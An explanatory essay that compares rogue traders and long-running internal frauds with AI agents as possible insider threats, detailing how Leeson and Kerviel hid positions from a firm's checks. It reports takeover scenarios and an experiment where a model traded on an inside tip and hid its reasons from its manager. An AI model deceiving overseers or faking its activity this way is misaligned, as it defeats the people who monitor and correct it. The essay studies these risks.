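# Rogue traders and long-running internal frauds as analogues of AI systems exploiting the firms that host them

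## What is a rogue trader, and why compare one with an AI system?

A rogue trader is an employee of a bank or trading firm who takes unauthorised market positions and hides them from the employer. The best known are Nick Leeson, whose losses in Singapore brought down the London merchant bank Barings in 1995, and Jérôme Kerviel, whose trades cost the French bank Société Générale billions of euros in January 2008. In *Essays on rogue traders and collusive rogue trading* (2018), Hagen Rafeld groups these two with Kweku Adoboli of the Swiss bank UBS, who closely copied Kerviel's scheme, and puts the three traders' combined loss at 10.5 billion dollars. Rafeld considers rogue trading a recurring phenomenon and attributes public interest in it to the contrast in scale between a very large organisation and the single employee who gets it into enormous trouble.

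Rogue trading is a rare and expensive form of occupational fraud, which is fraud that people commit against the organisations they work for. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Most occupational fraud doesn't involve financial markets. Rita Crundwell, for example, ran the finances of the small city of Dixon, Illinois, and spent two decades moving the city's money into an account she controlled.

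Companies now give comparable access to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and their own access rights. In an essay reprinted by the publisher O'Reilly, Q McCallum wrote that such agents and rogue traders "pose similar insider threats to their employers". McCallum expects companies to deploy agents with broad reach and too little oversight, and sees scope as the main difference, since rogue traders work in investment banks and agents will work almost everywhere. This is a prediction based on how companies are likely to deploy agents, and it leaves open how closely agents and rogue traders resemble each other in practice. Judging the resemblance requires some background on what a rogue trader does.

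### How a trading firm divides its work

Suppose Anna is a trader at a small bank. She works in the front office, which makes the trades. Colleagues in the middle office check how much risk she is taking and whether her reported profits are real. The back office confirms each trade with the other party (the counterparty), pays or collects the money, and keeps the records.

Anna trades futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed today. Hers are on a stock market index. Nobody can deliver an index, so the two sides settle the difference between the agreed price and the index in cash. Each contract is worth €10 per index point. With the index at 5,000, one contract gives her the same exposure as €50,000 of shares, and she buys 100, for an exposure of €5 million. Her position, meaning what she stands to gain or lose when the price moves, is €1,000 per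 point.

To do this, the bank only has to deposit part of the €5 million with the exchange, perhaps a tenth. The exchange then recalculates gains and losses every evening. If the index falls by 100 points, Anna's position has lost €100,000, and the exchange issues a margin call, which is a demand for cash to cover the loss on a position that is still open. If the bank does not pay promptly, the exchange closes the position.

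Anna's instructions allow her to hold such a position only with a hedge, a second position that gains when the first one loses. So when she buys 100 contracts at 5,000 on one exchange, she is supposed to sell 100 contracts on the same index at 5,002 on another. However the index moves afterwards, gains on one side offset losses on the other, and the bank keeps the two-point gap, worth €2,000. The profit is small, and the bank regards the trade as almost free of risk.

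Now suppose she buys the 100 contracts but never sells the other 100. Instead she enters a fictitious trade in the bank's system, a sale that no counterparty has agreed to. The purchase and the sale net to zero on the middle office's screens, so the bank appears to be running no risk when its actual exposure is €1,000 a point.

The false entry leaves traces. When the back office tries to confirm the sale, it finds no buyer. A reconciliation, in which staff compare two independent records of the same transactions, would check the bank's books against the exchange's statement and find 100 contracts bought and none sold. The cash would not balance either. After a fall of 100 points, the bank pays out €100,000 on the real purchase and collects nothing on the imaginary sale, whereas a true hedge would have brought in about as much as went out. Anna can therefore keep going only if she has some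 control over the back office's records or can give its staff explanations that they accept. Firms try to prevent the first by segregation of duties, the rule that no one person may both carry out a transaction and record or check it, but no rule of that kind prevents staff from accepting a false explanation.

### Unauthorised trading, embezzlement and fraud on outsiders

Anna has not stolen anything. If the index rises, the bank keeps the profit, and she gains only indirectly, through a bonus or a reputation as a gifted trader. Embezzlement, by contrast, is the theft of money or goods by someone the owner trusted to look after them. The two offences develop differently over time, though newspapers tend to conflate them. An embezzler gains roughly what the victim loses, and can limit each year's theft to an amount nobody is likely to miss. A rogue trader cannot control the size or timing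 of the loss, which depend on the market, and a hidden loss leads to margin calls, which are demands for real money, within a day or so. One would therefore expect embezzlers to go undetected for longer and rogue traders to do more damage per month, and the individual cases can be used to check this.

Bernard Madoff, whose name often appears in the same lists, committed a third kind of fraud. He owned the investment firm that bore his name and used it to defraud its clients. He took their savings, sent them statements of invented returns, and paid their withdrawals out of other clients' deposits, until the scheme collapsed in December 2008. Because he had no employer to deceive, his case is of little use for understanding how someone exploits a host institution, which is the organisation whose money, systems and reputation an insider uses for purposes it has not approved.

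Some cases don't fit these definitions neatly. Rafeld devotes much of his dissertation to what he calls collusive rogue trading, in which traders act together with supervisors or even executives. His examples include currency trading at National Australia Bank and the manipulation of the LIBOR interest rate. When managers take part, it is hard to say who the host is and whether it was deceived. The same doubt applies to some famous solo cases, in which the trader later claimed that his superiors knew.

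### What the host supplies

Anna could not have committed her small fraud alone. The bank's capital paid the deposit and met the margin calls. Her job gave her a login and the right to trade on the exchange. The same system recorded her false trade and her honest ones, so the false one looked just as authoritative. The bank's reputation got her terms that neither exchange would have offered a private person of her means.

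The host firm also gives a rogue trader the benefit of the doubt. Trading firms often make innocent booking errors, so a clerk who finds a sale without a counterparty will usually assume it's a mistake and ask the trader to sort it out. If an outsider broke into the system and left the same discrepancy, the firm would start looking for an intruder.

### Where the comparison comes from

Interest in these cases as evidence about AI began with an argument about conquest. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether an AI system that started with very little could come to dominate the world, and looked for people who had done something similar. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses and set out to conquer an empire of several million. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque,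 usually with about a thousand Europeans, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning can occasionally win very quickly, but acknowledged that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued that takeover is largely diplomatic, with each victory bringing allies who help to win the next. By his figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops at the final assault on the Aztec capital, and at least 80,000 native warriors fought beside them. Kokotajlo was arguing against the view that an AI would start in a laboratory with hardly any money and would need god-like intelligence or technology to outmatch everyone else.

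One can accept all of this history and still reject the analogy. The conquerors' ships, steel and horses came from a society of millions, which could send more. A misaligned AI, one whose goals or actions depart from what its developers or users intended, would have no such society behind it. It would depend on the people it was working against for chips, electricity and repairs. Kokotajlo's own thought experiment can also support this objection. He imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving, and he doubts that they would have taken Mexico. He means to show that the conquest required experience as well as technology. But the conquerors' experience also came from their home societies, since, as he notes, the Portuguese had been conquering ports and building forts for more than a hundred years.

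AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a more general case for this kind of doubt. It contrasts Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from his society, and how much of it he can use depends on his place there, such as whether he has a job or whether anyone listens to him. If an AI's power also comes from society, that power depends on what people choose to grant.

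Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had little support from home. They received reinforcements, but nothing close to the full strength of Spain or Portugal. He grants that claiming to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. Cortés made this claim even though his expedition was illegal. His superiors sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, and he defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. He used the crown's name while its officers were trying to arrest him, much as a rogue trader uses the name of a bank.

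Another reply is that an AI would need a substitute for a home society, but that the company running it and the wider economy could provide one. Holden Karnofsky described how this might work in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. AI systems might use security holes in a company's servers to fake the signs of their own activity, so that they seemed to be doing the company's work while using its server farm as a headquarters. From there they might recruit human allies or send money to outside accounts. Karnofsky starts from strong premises, assuming AI systems with roughly human abilities that cooperate against people and estimating that the first developer of such a system could run several hundred million copies for a year. He offers the faked activity as one possible route and gives no case in which anything of the kind has worked.

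Human insiders are such cases, on a smaller scale. Leeson and Kerviel looked like productive employees while they used their desks for something else, and they depended on the firm for almost everything they did. Evidence that host firms sustained people like them for years would support the reply somewhat. The reply would be weaker if the money ran out quickly, or if the insiders never turned what they took into anything that survived discovery.

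The way people gain power at work is another reason to look at fraud in particular. AI Impacts points out that people get power from the economy mostly by earning wages, and that AI systems will probably receive none, because the proceeds of their work go to their owners. On that account, an AI could work inside a company indefinitely without becoming more powerful. The argument allows one exception, which is that an AI could gain some influence by doing its assigned job in a way that also slightly furthers its own goals. Embezzlers and rogue traders used that exception, since each had a salary and found a way to draw on the firm for far more.

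### Who counts as an insider

The usual definitions of an insider cover more than spies and disgruntled employees. The United States' National Insider Threat Task Force, in a 2012 text quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), refers to someone who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition also covers both intentional and unintentional harm. Besides passwords and entry to buildings, access can include a special understanding of the organisation, which would let an insider exploit weak points that a stranger would never notice. Applied to companies, the definition of an insider is anyone or anything with authorised access to an organisation's resources, whether or not it means harm.

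The words "or anything" are an extension. Pistillo and colleagues observe that most of the official frameworks refer to "a person" or "personnel", and argue, in a memorandum written largely at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that governments should apply them to AI models as well. Dropping malice from the definition makes this extension much easier, because nobody then has to settle what an AI system intends. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, illustrates that difficulty with an experiment in which a language model, acting as a trader, received an inside tip about a stock and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved. The model then hid its reasons when it reported to its manager. The same work cautions that such examples, though they look like deceit, have explanations that involve nothing like a human intention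 to deceive. The firm would face the same trade and the same false report whatever the explanation.

*I'm Sorry Dave* also says that few AI insiders have come to light partly because no one has been looking for them. Human fraud has a longer record, which includes official inquiries and criminal trials. We can look directly to that record for what let the fraudsters continue and what exposed them. The remaining question is how much of this applies to an AI system, which may have an employee's access without an employee's salary, career or fear of prison.

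## How did Nick Leeson ruin Barings with the bank's own money?

Barings had done business in London for more than 230 years when administrators took control of it on 26 February 1995. Nick Leeson, the 28-year-old general manager of its futures subsidiary in Singapore, had been making unauthorised trades since 1992. By 27 February, those trades had lost £827 million, more than twice the whole group's capital of about £350 million.

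Two official inquiries reconstructed what happened. The Board of Banking Supervision, a body attached to the Bank of England, published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) in July, and inspectors working for Singapore's finance ministry published theirs in October. Neither team had all the evidence it wanted. Presenting the British findings to Parliament, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, said the Board had been unable to determine Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone. Legal obstacles had kept documents in Singapore from the Board, and Leeson had declined to cooperate, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1995).

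### Account 88888

Leeson joined Barings in 1989 and worked mainly in settlements, a back-office job. In early 1992 he applied to a British regulator to register as a dealer. Outlook's *Lessons From Leeson*, citing the Singapore findings, recounts that the regulator discovered he had falsely denied having unpaid court judgments for debt. Barings sent him to Singapore the same year. In March 1992 James Bax, who ran the group's office there, wrote in a memo that Barings was "in danger of setting up a structure which subsequently proves disastrous". Singapore futures exchange officials released the memo after the collapse, and the Los Angeles Times quoted it in *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995).

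Barings' subsidiary Barings Futures Singapore began trading on the SIMEX exchange on 1 July 1992, with Leeson running both trading and settlement. *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek's study of his trading strategy, explains that Barings saw no need to separate the two jobs because he and his staff would only carry out orders for clients of other Barings companies. In 2003, ruling on the subsidiary's claim against its former auditors, a High Court judge held that small brokers in Singapore usually worked this way and that it raised the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally, according to the barristers' summary in Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003). But by early 1993 Leeson was also trading with Barings' own money, while still running the office that checked his trades.

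On 3 July 1992, two days after the subsidiary opened, Leeson created an account numbered 88888 and booked the first trade in it. The firm's system listed it as an error account, where traders put small mistakes until they can correct them, normally the same day. The exchange's system listed it as a client of Barings. So many trades passed through the account in its first month that Singapore's inspectors ruled out error correction as its only purpose. Around 8 July, Leeson had a software consultant remove the account from the daily reports that Singapore sent to London. *Not Just One Man*, a case study built on the British inquiry's figures, reports that the account still appeared in one file London received, which listed margin payments.

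### The permitted trades and the hidden ones

Barings allowed Leeson only to execute clients' orders and to make the kind of hedged trade that Anna's bank wanted from her, which traders call arbitrage. He could arbitrage between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which both offered futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares. He could also make similar trades in futures on Japanese government bonds. Barings called this business "switching".

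Leeson held unhedged positions in account 88888. By early 1995 these came to three bets, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995): that Japanese shares would rise, that Japanese bonds would fall, and that the share index would not move much. He made the third bet by selling options, which Barings had never allowed him to do. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, and the seller immediately receives a fee, called the premium. Leeson sold options in pairs, one to buy the index and one to sell it at the same price, a combination called a straddle.

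Suppose the fixed price is 19,000 and the two premiums together come to 1,000 points. If the index stands at 19,000 when the options expire, the seller keeps all 1,000. If it stands at 17,000, he pays out 2,000 and loses 1,000 overall, and the loss grows with every further point the index falls. Leeson sold more than 37,000 of these pairs over fourteen months. Each sale was a bet on a quiet market, and it also brought cash into an account that constantly needed it.

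Meanwhile he reported excellent results from the arbitrage, which he produced with cross trades, in which one broker acts for both buyer and seller. The exchange permitted these at the market price if the broker had first offered the deal to everyone else. Leeson crossed trades between 88888 and the arbitrage accounts and told his settlement staff to record different prices. On 20 January 1995, for instance, 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts from an arbitrage account at 18,950, but the firm's books showed an average price of 19,019. Each point on a contract was worth 500 yen, so the 69 invented points gave the arbitrage account a profit of about 240 million yen and 88888 an equal loss. The staff also split the large trades into smaller ones at assorted prices so they would look like a day's ordinary arbitrage.

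The gap between reported and real results widened every year. The 1993 to 1995 figures come from the British inquiry, as cited in *Not Just One Man*. The 1992 figure comes from the website Riskglossary. A university handout reprints Riskglossary's account of the case along with Wikipedia's article *Barings Bank*.

| Date | Hidden loss to date | Loss as a share of £350m capital | Profit Leeson reported for the period |
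|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1992 | about £2m | 1% | – |
| End of 1993 | £23m | 7% | £8.8m |
| End of 1994 | £208m | 59% | £28.5m |
| 27 February 1995 | £827m | 236% | £18.6m (two months) |

Closing the remaining positions raised the final cost to £927 million. Leeson lost £185 million in 1994, but the group's draft accounts for that year showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, after setting aside the same amount for bonuses. His managers proposed a bonus of $720,000 for him.

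### How London paid for the losses

False entries hid the losses in 88888 from accountants, but Leeson still had to meet SIMEX's margin calls in cash. At first he paid them with option premiums and customers' margin, because SIMEX required the subsidiary to collect considerably more margin from customers than it had to pass on. He also reduced the calls by entering fictitious trades at the end of the day and reversing them in the morning. Brown and Steenbeek reproduce an example from the Singapore findings in which a client has sold 30,000 contracts and 88888 has bought 27,000, so the exchange requires margin on all 57,000. Leeson's staff then record a false sale of 26,000 contracts by 88888, which reduces its purchases to 1,000. The exchange knows from the day's trading that the firm as a whole has sold 3,000 more contracts than it has bought. It therefore calculates that the firm has sold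 4,000 and bought 1,000, and requires margin on only 5,000.

Leeson also had to make the account look empty whenever an auditor might examine it. At the end of September 1992 he got London to send a payment that arrived on 1 October, and he recorded it as received on 30 September. In most months from February 1993 he had staff enter false items at the month's end and cancel them the next day. The High Court judge held that the auditors, Deloitte & Touche, were negligent to accept the backdated payment without investigating, since questions about it would have exposed the account.

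By early 1994 these methods no longer raised enough money, and Leeson asked London for dollars that were not tied to any particular customer. He argued that arbitrage earns little on each trade and so needs large volumes, with a deposit at both exchanges, which is true of arbitrage in general. He also claimed that SIMEX demanded extra "advance" margin during the day and that clients in other time zones could not pay in time. Late payments would have justified short loans at most, because clients would have repaid them within days, but the balance kept rising.

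By the end of 1994 the London and Tokyo offices had sent Singapore $354 million, and they sent another $835 million in the first two months of 1995. The total, £742 million, was more than double the group's capital, according to Davis (1995), in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled*. A bank can pay out more than its capital because most of the cash it handles is borrowed, and capital is only the owners' cushion against losses. According to The Independent's *Barings transfer dubbed \`criminal'*, Eddie George, the governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that £330 million had come from the group's bank itself, and that advancing such sums without informing the Bank of England was a criminal offence. The Bank of England had made this easier in 1993 by giving Barings an informal concession on the rule that a bank must give notice before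 it commits more than a quarter of its capital to one exposure. It took almost two years to restore the limit, and the Board could not determine whether that delay contributed to the collapse.

Several people in London noticed that the requests made no sense. From November 1994 the Singapore office usually asked for a round sum, half for clients' positions and half for the firm's own. Unrelated positions would hardly ever need identical amounts on the same day. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, noticed the matching amounts but blamed sloppy bookkeeping. In February 1995 Tony Railton, a settlements clerk, discovered that the staff in Singapore knew the total and made up a breakdown to match it. Managers believed they were lending the money to clients, but by Clarke's account they never asked why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against only £31 million of collateral.

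The judge in the auditors' case held that Deloitte's negligence had stopped causing the losses by the end of April 1994, because Barings in London was enabling Leeson to continue by sending him dollars and should by then have investigated. At that point the hidden loss was still a small fraction of its final size.

### The last six weeks

Leeson's straddles depended on the Nikkei staying roughly between 19,000 and 20,000. An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, and the index ended that week at 18,950. That Friday Leeson bought 10,814 Nikkei futures for account 88888, which had held no net position in them before the earthquake. The following Monday the index fell by 1,000 points. He had 27,158 contracts by 27 January and 60,846 by 22 February. At the end he held about half of all open March contracts. He had also sold about 28,000 bond futures with a face value of almost $20 billion,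 and he had 70,892 outstanding options that Barings in London did not know about.

The Osaka exchange published traders' positions every week, so rival firms could see much of Leeson's position there. Many assumed that Barings had an offsetting position elsewhere, because they thought no firm with so little capital would take such a bet unhedged. Leeson's managers assumed the same, although they could have checked.

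Leeson had traded without authority for more than two and a half years, but three quarters of the hidden loss arose in the last eight weeks, when the market moved against positions larger than any he had held before. In early February, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, he had at one point regained everything he had lost since New Year. Then all his markets moved against him. Davis counts £547 million lost in the last three weeks, £144 million of it on a single day. On 23 February Barings could not meet its margin requirements on SIMEX, and Leeson fled Singapore. The Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1, and a Singapore court later sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison.

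### Warnings and responses

The first detailed warning came from Barings' internal auditors, who in August 1994 reported an "excessive concentration of powers" in Singapore and a significant risk that the general manager could override the controls. They recommended that Leeson stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and approving the reconciliations with both SIMEX and the bank. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them Leeson would give up all four functions immediately, but Leeson kept them until the end. Senior managers considered appointing someone experienced to run the back office but decided there was not enough work for a full-time post. Nobody in London checked whether Singapore had carried out the main recommendations, and nobody sent the audit to the Bank of England.

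On 5 January 1995 SIMEX asked the subsidiary to explain a discrepancy of about $100 million in the margin payments of a customer account numbered 88888, but received no adequate answer. On 11 January Yu Chuan Soo, a senior vice-president of the exchange, wrote to Jones. *Barings was warned twice about disaster* (Eisenhammer, 1995) reports that Soo complained that nobody could explain the shortfall while Leeson was away, and suspected that Barings had broken the exchange's rules by financing a customer's positions. Jones therefore had the number of the secret account more than six weeks before the collapse. He let Leeson draft the reply, and the operational heads in London did not receive a copy of the letter. On 8 February officials of the exchange met Hawes and a colleague and expressed concern about Barings' risk. The two men assured them that Barings had enough credit to meet its obligations.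 The Singapore inspectors criticised SIMEX for accepting such assurances at face value.

A third warning, also in January, came from Coopers & Lybrand, which had taken over as the subsidiary's auditor. It found that about £50 million was missing (the sources give between $75 million and $83 million). An American firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, appeared to owe the money for an options deal. Leeson had invented the deal to cover the hole in 88888 at the end of 1994, and prosecutors in Singapore alleged that he had forged the paperwork. Managers in London heard two incompatible explanations. Either Leeson had arranged an options deal without permission, or someone had paid the wrong firm by mistake, which would have meant that the back office had mislaid tens of millions of pounds. Peter Norris, the chief executive of the investment bank, told a colleague on 6 February that the problem was an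 "operational error", and two committees heard the same explanation over the following week, the second of them thirteen days before the collapse.

### Where the two inquiries disagree

The British Board blamed the collapse on Leeson's deceit, a failure of controls and confusion among managers. Singapore's inspectors, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, accused two managers, Norris and Bax, of a cover-up. They said both men had played down the missing £50 million and discouraged independent investigation of it, and that Norris had concealed the matter from other directors. Both men denied this, but the inspectors wrote that they could not accept the denials. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reports that the inspectors thought the wider management could have stayed ignorant of account 88888 only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth". The inspectors noted that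 managers found the account within hours of Leeson's disappearance. They also said that Baring Securities had received details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

Each inquiry also had an institution in its own country to consider. The British Board was part of the Bank of England, which supervised Barings, although the Board's independent members reviewed the Bank of England's conduct separately and found fault with it. The Singapore inspectors accused the Bank of England of obstructing their work and did not mention the role of Singapore's own central bank.

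The two sets of findings disagree less than their language suggests. Lim and Tan's charge of concealment concerns January and February 1995. They thought it hardly mattered whether managers had known of the account before then, since anyone who looked into the position would have found the account. Neither set of findings shows that Norris or Bax knew of the losses in 1993. The inspectors admitted that their explanation of Norris's motive was conjecture. They suggested that he would not have wanted people to learn of a failure larger than the £11 million lost under his predecessor.

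Later proceedings point more to incompetence than to conspiracy. The South China Morning Post's *Bax escapes Barings prosecution* reports that Singapore decided not to prosecute Bax or Jones. In London, a judge disqualified three other directors for four to six years for serious incompetence. *Directors' Duties*, a teaching note on the case, says their failures included never challenging Leeson's requests for money. Ron Baker, one of the three, had an obvious interest in blaming others when he told a parliamentary committee that they had hidden the £50 million matter from him and fraudulently used his name to satisfy the auditors.

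The dispute matters because the hidden loss at the end of January was only about a quarter of the final loss. Lim and Tan thought Barings could probably have survived if managers had acted before February.

### What doubling does to a host

Leeson may have bought more as the market fell because doubling up had worked for him before. In his memoir, *Rogue Trader* (1996), he describes trading through the spring of 1993 "increasingly sure that my doubling up and doubling up would pay off", and writes that a loss of £6 million turned back into profit that July. Gamblers have long used a stricter version of this method, and its arithmetic shows how the size of the host's funds affects the outcome.

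A gambler bets £1 on a fair coin. If he loses he bets £2, then £4, and doubles again after every loss until he wins. One win at any point recovers all the earlier losses and leaves him £1 ahead, which ends the round. He fails only if he runs out of money first. Suppose he can afford n losses in a row. He will suffer n straight losses with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and they cost him 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹, which adds up to 2ⁿ − 1. Otherwise he wins £1. His expected gain is

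(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) × 1 − 2⁻ⁿ × (2ⁿ − 1) = 0.

However large n is, doubling earns nothing on average. It exchanges many small gains for a rare, very large loss.

If the first stake is £1 million, the gambler doubles it after each loss, and an employer supplies the money, £350 million covers eight straight losses, which total £255 million. The remaining £95 million is not enough for the ninth stake of £256 million. With £750 million he can pay for nine losses but not for a tenth stake of £512 million.

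| Money available | Straight losses he can pay for | Loss when he fails | Chance of failure in one round | Chance over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £350m | 8 | £255m | 1 in 256 | about 32% |
| £750m | 9 | £511m | 1 in 512 | about 18% |

The larger sum halves the gambler's chance of failing in each round, so a richer host postpones the failure, but it also doubles the loss. A host with £350 million of capital that limits the gambler to that amount loses £255 million and survives, badly hurt, but if it lets him have £750 million, much of it borrowed, it loses £511 million and is insolvent, as in the second row. Barings had about £350 million of capital and sent Leeson about £750 million.

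The gambler looks skilled until the bad run comes. With £350 million, he has roughly a two-in-three chance of winning 100 rounds out of 100 and showing a steady profit of £100 million. Brown and Steenbeek consider this the main danger of doubling, because a firm that sees only the results will tend to give such a trader more money. At Barings, the false bookings did much to make Leeson look successful, because they showed regular profits whether or not his hidden bets had paid off.

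### Testing for doubling in the exchange's data

Leeson's memoir is weak evidence for what he did, so Brown and Steenbeek looked for signs of doubling in market data. If a large trader was buying more after each loss, they reasoned, trading volume on SIMEX should have risen the day after prices moved against him, but not in the same way after they moved in his favour. They measured his likely loss each day by the return on Nikkei futures minus the return on bond futures, because he was betting that shares would rise and bonds would fall. They then estimated how strongly this measure predicted the next day's volume in three periods of about 75 trading days each.

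They found no significant relationship from July to October 1994. From November until the bankruptcy, volume in Nikkei futures rose significantly after Leeson's bad days but did not respond significantly to his good ones. They estimated that a day one percentage point worse for Leeson was followed by about 4,400 extra contracts, in a market that traded some 20,000 a day before the earthquake and 35,000 after it. The bond futures showed no such pattern.

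Brown and Steenbeek also had more direct evidence. The Singapore inspectors had published Leeson's daily positions for the last month, which they compared with his running gains and losses from late January. His net position grew as his losses grew, and he made only modest sales, when he was ahead. The relationship was significant at the 1% level.

The volume test supports Brown and Steenbeek's cautious conclusion that someone, "probably Leeson", was doubling. Total volume does not identify who traded. Account 88888 made up about 7.5% of it in January 1995, and the losses explain only about 9% of the variation in volume after bad days. The earthquake also falls within the critical period, and frightened investors trade more after a fall whatever Leeson does. Brown and Steenbeek reply that other research has found no such lopsided pattern in futures markets, but the study they cite covers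 American ones. More seriously, a weaker version of the pattern persisted after Leeson had gone. They attribute it to the sale of his positions in a falling market, which is plausible, but they cannot confirm it with their data.

The daily positions identify him, but they cover only about four weeks, in which the market mostly fell and he mostly bought. Any two series that each move in one direction for a month will be strongly correlated. His holding of Nikkei futures grew about two and a half times in the week to 27 January and slightly more than doubled over the next four weeks, far slower than doubling after every losing day. *Not Just One Man* mentions another possible motive, that he was trying to prop up the index to protect the options he had already sold. That aim would also have led him to buy more whenever prices fell, so neither test can distinguish the two motives.

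## How did Jérôme Kerviel hide positions worth €49 billion?

Leeson could continue his fraud because he ran his own back office and could persuade London to send him cash. Jérôme Kerviel was a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale. Other departments confirmed and recorded his trades, and the bank paid his margin calls without his asking. Yet in January 2008 he held a hidden position of €49 billion, about one and a half times the bank's capital.

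*Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's internal inspectors, gives the fullest account of Kerviel's methods. The inspectors worked for the victim, and a criminal investigation prevented them from questioning some of the people involved. The French courts later examined the same events, and a ruling by the Cour de cassation (2014), the country's highest court, quotes the testimony at length.

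Kerviel joined the bank's middle office in 2000, later became a trading assistant, and started as a trader on the Delta One desk in January 2005. He worked on turbo warrants, which are options that end early if the price of a share or index crosses a set barrier. He had to hedge the ones the bank sold to clients, and in 2007 he also began to arbitrage those of rival banks. Neither job called for bets on the direction of the market. The whole desk could carry at most €125 million of unhedged risk overnight, although managers tolerated some bets that traders closed the same day.

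### Three kinds of false entry

Most of Kerviel's false entries were imaginary hedges like Anna's. In 2007, for example, he hid bets of about €30 billion partly with invented forwards, which are futures agreed privately between two parties. He booked 55 of these on share indices against ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank. The inspectors counted 947 false trades of this general type. The counterparty field was blank in 358 of them, and the inspectors accept that a few of those may have been honest mistakes. Without those 358, the total is 589, which matches the appeal court's count.

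Kerviel could hide an open position with an invented hedge, but once he closed the position, the gain or loss was final and he had to hide it another way. He did this by entering a purchase and a sale of the same quantity at two made-up prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the solar company Solarworld at €63 and selling the same number at €53. The two trades left no position but created a false loss of €22.7 million, which cancelled out real profit. The inspectors found 115 such pairs.

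He also used provisions, which are corrections to the value that the computer system calculates for a portfolio. Trading assistants normally entered them, usually for a few hundred thousand euros at most, but the system also let traders enter them. Staff checked provisions only at the end of the month. On 8 November 2007 a provision of minus €527.9 million appeared in Kerviel's accounts and was gone the next day. The inspectors identified at least nine such provisions.

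The figures for his main portfolio in early 2007 show how closely he could match the false results to the real ones. They are in millions of euros, and smaller items account for the remaining differences.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real result on German index futures | −15.3 | +42.4 | −29.9 |
| Result of false trades | +16.3 | −44.0 | +29.3 |
| Result the portfolio reported | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

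### Why the back office did not find them

A false trade should fail as soon as the back office asks the counterparty to confirm it. Kerviel avoided this by giving many of his false trades a deferred start date, so that the two sides would exchange money or securities only weeks after agreeing the deal. Banks customarily confirmed such trades only about five days before that date. If he entered a sale on 1 June with a start date of 1 July, nobody would contact the counterparty until about 26 June. The bank had no check on cancelled trades, so he could cancel the sale on 20 June and replace it with one starting in August.

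Trades with ClickOptions needed no confirmation because it belonged to the same group as the bank, and accountants compared the two sets of books only once a month. Kerviel could also enter the counterparty as "pending", a label for clients the bank had not yet registered. Pending trades were included in the front office's risk figures but did not reach the back office's systems. He varied his methods, which made it less likely that the same clerk would question him twice. He had learned when each check took place during his years in the middle office.

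The cash was harder to disguise because the exchanges demanded real deposits and margin, but the size of the bank protected him. Its back office made one combined payment a day to FIMAT, the subsidiary that settled its futures trades, and checked that the total matched FIMAT's demand. From April 2007 Kerviel's trades accounted for an average of a quarter of the net deposits his division owed FIMAT's Frankfurt office, and for up to 60% in early November. FIMAT's daily statement listed the amount for each account, but the staff who received it did not analyse the breakdown or know that one of the accounts was entirely his. A monthly table of deposit costs would also have revealed him, but it went only to a manager five levels above him.

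### The growth of the positions

Kerviel's early bets were small. In July 2005 his manager discovered an unhedged position in shares of the insurer Allianz, reprimanded him, and warned that the bank could dismiss him if he did it again. The bet had made about €500,000, which the bank left out of his bonus calculation. Nobody noticed that he had entered a false hedge to conceal the position.

In the table below, a short position gains when prices fall and a long one gains when they rise.

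| Date | Hidden position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | about €10 million in shares |
| August 2006 | about €140 million in shares |
| 24 January 2007 | €850 million short in index futures |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion short |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion short |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion short, after he had closed the earlier position in August |
| 31 December 2007 | none in index futures |
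| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion long |

By the end of June 2007, Kerviel had a hidden loss of about €2.5 billion. Then markets fell, and he finished the year with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. In the first eighteen days of January 2008 he bet that markets would rise, but they kept falling. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it sold the position. After subtracting the 2007 profit, it put the net loss at €4.9 billion.

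Kerviel had to hide his profits because their size would have revealed the bets behind them. His gain for 2007 was as large as the result of his entire division, while his authorised arbitrage of rivals' warrants earned about €3 million. He told investigators that a manager would have made him close his position if he had not masked it. The first position he is known to have concealed made money, and he took his largest one when he was €1.5 billion ahead. His record therefore doesn't fit that well with the common explanation of rogue trading as an attempt to win back a loss before anyone finds out, which seems to describe Leeson's doubling.

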